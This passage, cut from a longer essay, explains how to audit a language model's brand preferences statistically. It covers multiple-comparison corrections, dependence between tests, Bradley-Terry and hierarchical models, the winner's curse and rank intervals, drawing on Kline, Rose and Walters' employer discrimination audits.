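independent answers per pair, against 194 for a single test. The whole audit needs about 95,000, and more if the auditor repeats wordings. An auditor who applied the correction but kept to 194 answers per pair would detect a 60% share only about 19% of the time.

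The number of answers per pair that Benjamini-Hochberg requires depends on how many pairs have a real preference. If 40 of the 190 pairs pass, the largest p-value among them can be at most 40 × 0.05/190, or about 0.0105, and about 290 answers per pair are enough. If only one pair has a real preference, the procedure is nearly as strict as Bonferroni.

### Brands that compete and pairs that overlap

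Brand tests are rarely independent. When the model picks one brand from a list, choosing Sony means not choosing any other brand, so the errors in the brands' estimated shares are negatively correlated. With k equally popular brands, the correlation between any two is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.5 for three brands but only about −0.05 for 20.

Comparisons that share a brand also have correlated errors. If the auditor measures 20 brands' shares from one set of answers and compares them two at a time, a sample that happens to overstate Sony's share will skew all 19 pairs that include Sony. When the shares are equally precise, the errors in "Sony minus Bose" and "Sony minus Apple" have a correlation of 0.5. Running each pair separately reduces this problem, but if every pair uses the same few wordings, a wording that happens to favor Sony will still help it against several rivals. The expected number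 of false findings remains 9.5, but they cluster, so one audit might have none and another 20, most of them about the same brand.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections remain valid however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one false positive is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances. The tests therefore don't need to be independent, although Gelman and colleagues write that Bonferroni implicitly assumes they are. When tests overlap heavily, the true error rate is usually well below 5%, and the auditor loses statistical power for no benefit.

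Benjamini-Hochberg has a weaker guarantee, which holds for independent tests and for a particular kind of positive dependence. *Inequalities for the false discovery rate (FDR) under dependence* (Heesen and Janssen, 2014) analyses both cases. A brand audit may meet neither condition, because competing shares are negatively related and differences between pairs can be related in either direction. Benjamini and Yekutieli's 2001 version is valid under any dependence. It divides every limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For the eight brands, the divisor is 2.72 and only A passes, so this version is stricter than Holm here. For 190 pairs, the divisor is 5.83.

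The auditor can also account for the dependence between comparisons by shuffling the data. If the model picks one brand from the same list in each run, the auditor randomly reassigns the brand names within every run, recalculates all 190 differences and records the largest. After several thousand shuffles, the auditor reports only the observed differences that exceed 95% of those maxima. Shuffling improves only slightly on Bonferroni when the auditor compares every pair. For 20 equally precise averages, it lowers the threshold from 3.65 standard errors to about 3.54. Shuffling also simulates a model with no preferences, so the 5% limit on the chance of any false positive is less certain if some brands do have an advantage.

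### Identifying employers that discriminate

The closest precedent for an audit of many named companies is *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022). Its goal was to find out which companies discriminate, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan had measured average discrimination across employers. Kline and colleagues registered an analysis plan and sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They aimed for 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and the other with a distinctively White name.

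On average, companies contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. For each company, Kline and colleagues calculated the gap at every job and tested whether the average was above zero. They used the number of jobs rather than applications as the sample size, just as a brand auditor should count wordings rather than runs. The table shows how many companies each method identifies at the 5% level. Kline and colleagues report the first and last counts, and the other two come from applying the procedures to their published p-values.

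| Method | Companies identified |
|---|---|
| No correction | 31 |
| Bonferroni or Holm | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 15 |
| Storey's q-values | 23 |

Storey's method finds more because it estimates how many companies don't discriminate, while Benjamini-Hochberg allows for the possibility that no company discriminates. If none did, about 45% of the p-values, or 48.6, would be above 0.55, but only 19 were. The ratio of the two, 39%, is an estimated upper limit on the share of companies with no gap. The expected number of false findings is multiplied by the same 39%, so the auditor can accept larger p-values. The largest q-value among the 23 companies was 0.047, so about one of them was probably a false finding.

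The count of 23 came from testing only for discrimination against Black applicants. When Kline and colleagues allowed for gaps in both directions, it fell to eight. They had some reason to use the narrower test, because the data were consistent with no company favouring Black names. A brand auditor usually has no such reason, because a model could favour or disfavour any brand. The employers also received separate applications, so their results were less closely related than the shares of brands in one list. A brand audit of the same size would therefore probably identify fewer brands with the same confidence.

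### One overall test, or one test per brand

Before testing any pairs, the auditor can ask whether the 20 brands differ at all. If the model picks one brand per answer in 1,000 independent answers, each brand should get 50 picks when there is no preference. The chi-squared statistic is

χ² = Σ (picks − 50)² / 50

summed over the brands, and a value above about 30.1 is significant at the 5% level. This uses all the data in a single test, and a result well below the limit is a good reason not to search the pairs for something to report.

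However, the overall test can't identify which brand is favoured. Kline and colleagues had this problem when they tested companies for gender discrimination. Fourteen companies had p-values below 0.05, when chance alone would produce about five, and an overall test confirmed that some companies discriminated. But at a 5% false discovery rate, they could identify only one, a clothing retailer that disfavoured men.

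Pair tests still need correction for multiple comparisons after a significant overall test. Suppose the model strongly favours Sony and treats the other 19 brands alike. The overall test will be significant because of Sony, but the 171 pairs without Sony will still produce about 8.6 false findings on average at the 5% level.

Comparing each brand with the category average reduces 190 tests to 20. In a forced choice, the auditor can measure how often each brand wins against the other 19 combined. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, detecting an average win rate of 60% takes about 370 independent answers per brand. Each answer counts for two brands, so the audit needs about 3,700 answers in total, compared with 95,000 for testing all pairs.

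The comparison suits a question such as "Does the model disfavour our brand?", but the result depends on which rivals the auditor includes. If Sony wins every time and the other 19 brands are evenly matched, each of the 19 has an average win rate of 9/19, or 47.4%. With enough data, the auditor would report that the model disfavours all 19, even though its only preference is for Sony.

### A Bradley-Terry model of pairwise wins

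A Bradley-Terry model gives each brand a single strength, β, and uses the difference between two strengths to predict the result of a forced choice:

P(i beats j) = exp(β_i) / (exp(β_i) + exp(β_j))

If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 for each pair. The Bradley-Terry model multiplies them to predict odds of 2.25 to 1 for A against C, a win rate of 69%, even if the auditor never tested that pair. The auditor can also add a term for the advantage of being listed first.

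Fitting one statistical model to all the pairs can greatly reduce the number of answers needed, because every pair contributes to every estimate. With 20 brands of similar strength and equal numbers of answers for each pair, the difference between two brands can be estimated with a tenth as many answers per pair as direct comparison would need for the same precision. About 50 answers per pair, or 9,500 in total, could replace 500 per pair.

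The Bradley-Terry model assumes that one strength per brand is enough to predict how often a language model will choose each brand over another. But a language model might choose Sony over Bose for its noise cancelling, Bose over Apple for comfort and Apple over Sony for its software. No set of strengths can describe this cycle, and the Bradley-Terry model would give the three brands roughly equal strengths. The auditor should therefore compare the predicted win rates with the observed ones, though with 50 answers per pair this check can detect only large differences.

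A Bradley-Terry model also doesn't solve the problem of many tests, because the strengths of 20 brands still have 190 pairwise differences. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) notes that conventional tests of every pair would need a correction. It says the issue is still unclear for Bayesian comparisons, but cites a suggestion by Gelman and colleagues that a hierarchical model removes the problem.

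### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model treats the brands' true advantages as draws from a common distribution and pulls each noisy estimate towards the mean. If y is a brand's measured advantage, σ its standard error, μ the average over all brands and τ the standard deviation of the true advantages, the new estimate is

(τ² · y + σ² · μ) / (τ² + σ²)

Suppose a brand has a measured advantage of 12 points with a standard error of 6, and true advantages across brands average zero with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate of the brand's true advantage falls to 2.4 points, because a measured advantage of 12 is much more likely to come from noise than from a true advantage four standard deviations above average. With 16 times as many independent answers, the standard error would be 1.5, and the same measured advantage would give an estimate of 9.6 points.

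Gelman and colleagues tested this approach with simulations based on experiments in eight schools that coached pupils for an American university entrance exam. In each of 1,000 simulations, they gave the schools slightly different true effects, added large noise (standard errors between 9 and 18 points) and compared all 28 pairs of schools.

| Standard deviation of true effects | Method | Significant pairs | Significant pairs with the right direction |
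|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate tests | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate tests | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, separate tests found at least one significant pair in 47% of the simulations, and the hierarchical model did in 5%. Hierarchical models aren't always more cautious, though. When Gelman and colleagues compared average mathematics scores in American states, where the true differences are large, a hierarchical model found a larger number of clear differences than a false discovery rate correction did.

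They also object to how the classical corrections define a false finding. They argue that two schools never have exactly equal effects, so it makes little sense to guard against calling equal schools different. The errors that matter are getting the direction of a difference wrong and exaggerating its size. Two brands are probably never exactly equal either, since a language model is unlikely to give two names exactly the same probability. I find this argument persuasive for an audit that aims to describe a model's preferences across a whole market.

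A hierarchical model is less persuasive when the auditor wants to accuse one company's model of disfavouring one brand. Holm's guarantee holds whatever the true preferences are, while the accuracy of a hierarchical model depends on its assumptions about them. The formula above assumes that the advantages follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are rare. They can be more common in some markets, as in ChoiceEval's smartphone lists, where Samsung appeared more than 90% of the time. Kline and colleagues found that a similar formula pulled estimates for the most discriminatory employers too far towards the average, and they preferred a distribution whose shape they estimated from the data. An auditor should also avoid pulling famous and invented brands towards the same mean, for example by giving each group its own.

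Gelman and colleagues accept that a classical correction can be reasonable when true differences are close to zero. Their example is a study that reported an eight-point gap in the proportion of girls between the children of attractive parents and those of other parents. Real differences in this proportion are typically below one percentage point, so a gap that large was implausible from the start. A Bonferroni correction for 20 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.0025, so the study's p-value of 0.015 is no longer significant.

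### Why the top brand's lead is too large

The brand with the highest measured win rate usually leads partly by chance. Suppose 20 brands all have a true win rate of 50%, and the auditor measures each with 100 independent answers. The standard error is 5 points, and the highest of the 20 estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The top brand will therefore tend to have a measured win rate of about 59%. With 400 answers per brand, it would be about 55%.

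Statisticians call this the winner's curse. An ordinary 95% confidence interval doesn't account for it, because the calculation assumes the auditor chose the brand before seeing the data. *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) found substantial upward bias in uncorrected estimates for the best-performing policies, including in data on charitable giving. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a corrected interval that adapts to the amount of selection bias. It allows any dependence between the candidates, which suits competing brands.

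Correcting the estimate doesn't always improve it. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the uncorrected estimate performs best when the true differences are large, because chance then has little influence on which candidate wins. It also performs best when the only aim is to pick the best candidate. But an audit usually reports how much a model favours a brand, so the bias matters.

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to collect a confirmation sample. The auditor uses the first set of answers to choose a few brands or pairs, then collects new answers and reports only the new estimates, which aren't affected by luck in the first sample. The new sample needs new wordings as well as new runs, because a wording that happened to favour Sony the first time would favour it again. It also has to use the same version of the model.

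A confirmation round also reduces the number of tests. With five pairs, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance threshold at 0.01, and detecting a 60% share takes about 290 independent answers per pair. But the first round has to be large enough to find the right pairs. If the auditor screens 190 pairs with 50 answers each, and only one has a true 60% share, that pair will reach the top five about one time in five.

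Kline and colleagues ran a similar check, using each employer's gap in the first three waves of their experiment to predict its gap in the last two. After they allowed for noise in the later waves, the correlation was 0.7, so the differences between employers were largely stable.

The auditor should pre-register the confirmation sample by publishing a dated plan before collecting it. The plan should list the brands, wordings, personas, coding rules, main tests and correction for multiple tests. The auditor can still explore the data further, but readers can see which findings came from planned tests and how many tests the plan included.

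### Intervals for ranks, and grades

A league table of brands can look much more certain than the data justify. Mogstad and colleagues published a method in 2024 for calculating which ranks are compatible with the data, and *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) applies it to a ranking of societies. For brands, the auditor first calculates an interval for the difference between every two:

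difference ± c × standard error

The multiplier c is larger than 1.96, so that all the intervals are correct together in 95% of audits. The auditor then counts how many brands are clearly ahead of a given brand and how many are clearly behind it. With K brands, its possible ranks run from

1 + (brands clearly ahead) to K − (brands clearly behind)

Suppose Sony has the highest share of 20 brands, and the intervals show it clearly ahead of 12 and clearly behind none. Its true rank could be anything from 1 to 8. If no difference is clear, every brand's rank interval runs from 1 to 20. Unlike a hierarchical model, this method needs no assumption about how the brands' true shares are distributed. The *csranks* package (Morgen and Wilhelm, 2024) calculates the rank intervals. It draws on earlier work that ranked political parties by how often people chose them, and brand shares from a forced choice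 have the same form.

Grades are easier to read than 20 overlapping intervals. In the 2023 version of *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters first tested a grading method on the 76 first names from their experiment, which form 2,850 pairs. They gave a wrong ordering four times the weight of a correct one. For a single pair, this means ranking one name above the other only if the probability of being right is at least 80%, and otherwise giving both the same grade. A complete ranking would have put an expected 28% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 7% for two grades.

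The improvement is partly due to ties, which never count as errors. With 53 names in one grade and 23 in the other, the grades order only 53 × 23 = 1,219 of the 2,850 pairs. An error rate of 7% across all pairs is about 200 errors, so about 16% of the ordered pairs were probably wrong.

The final version of *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024) graded 97 employers on their treatment of Black applicants. Using three grades limited the expected share of all pairs ordered wrongly to 3.9%. When Kline and colleagues also used each company's industry to improve the estimates, they obtained four grades, and that share rose to 5.6%. However, the four grades ordered about 57% of the pairs instead of 29%, and the expected error rate among ordered pairs fell from about 14% to 10%. An auditor who grades brands should therefore report both how many pairs the grades order and how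 many of those are expected to be wrong.

Kline and colleagues withheld the companies' names in 2022 and published them with the grades in 2024. Companies with the worst of the four grades contacted White applicants an estimated 23% more often than Black applicants, and those with the best grade had very small gaps. The report card lists each company's estimated gap and its uncertainty next to the grade, and Kline and colleagues state that the estimates are not a legal assessment.
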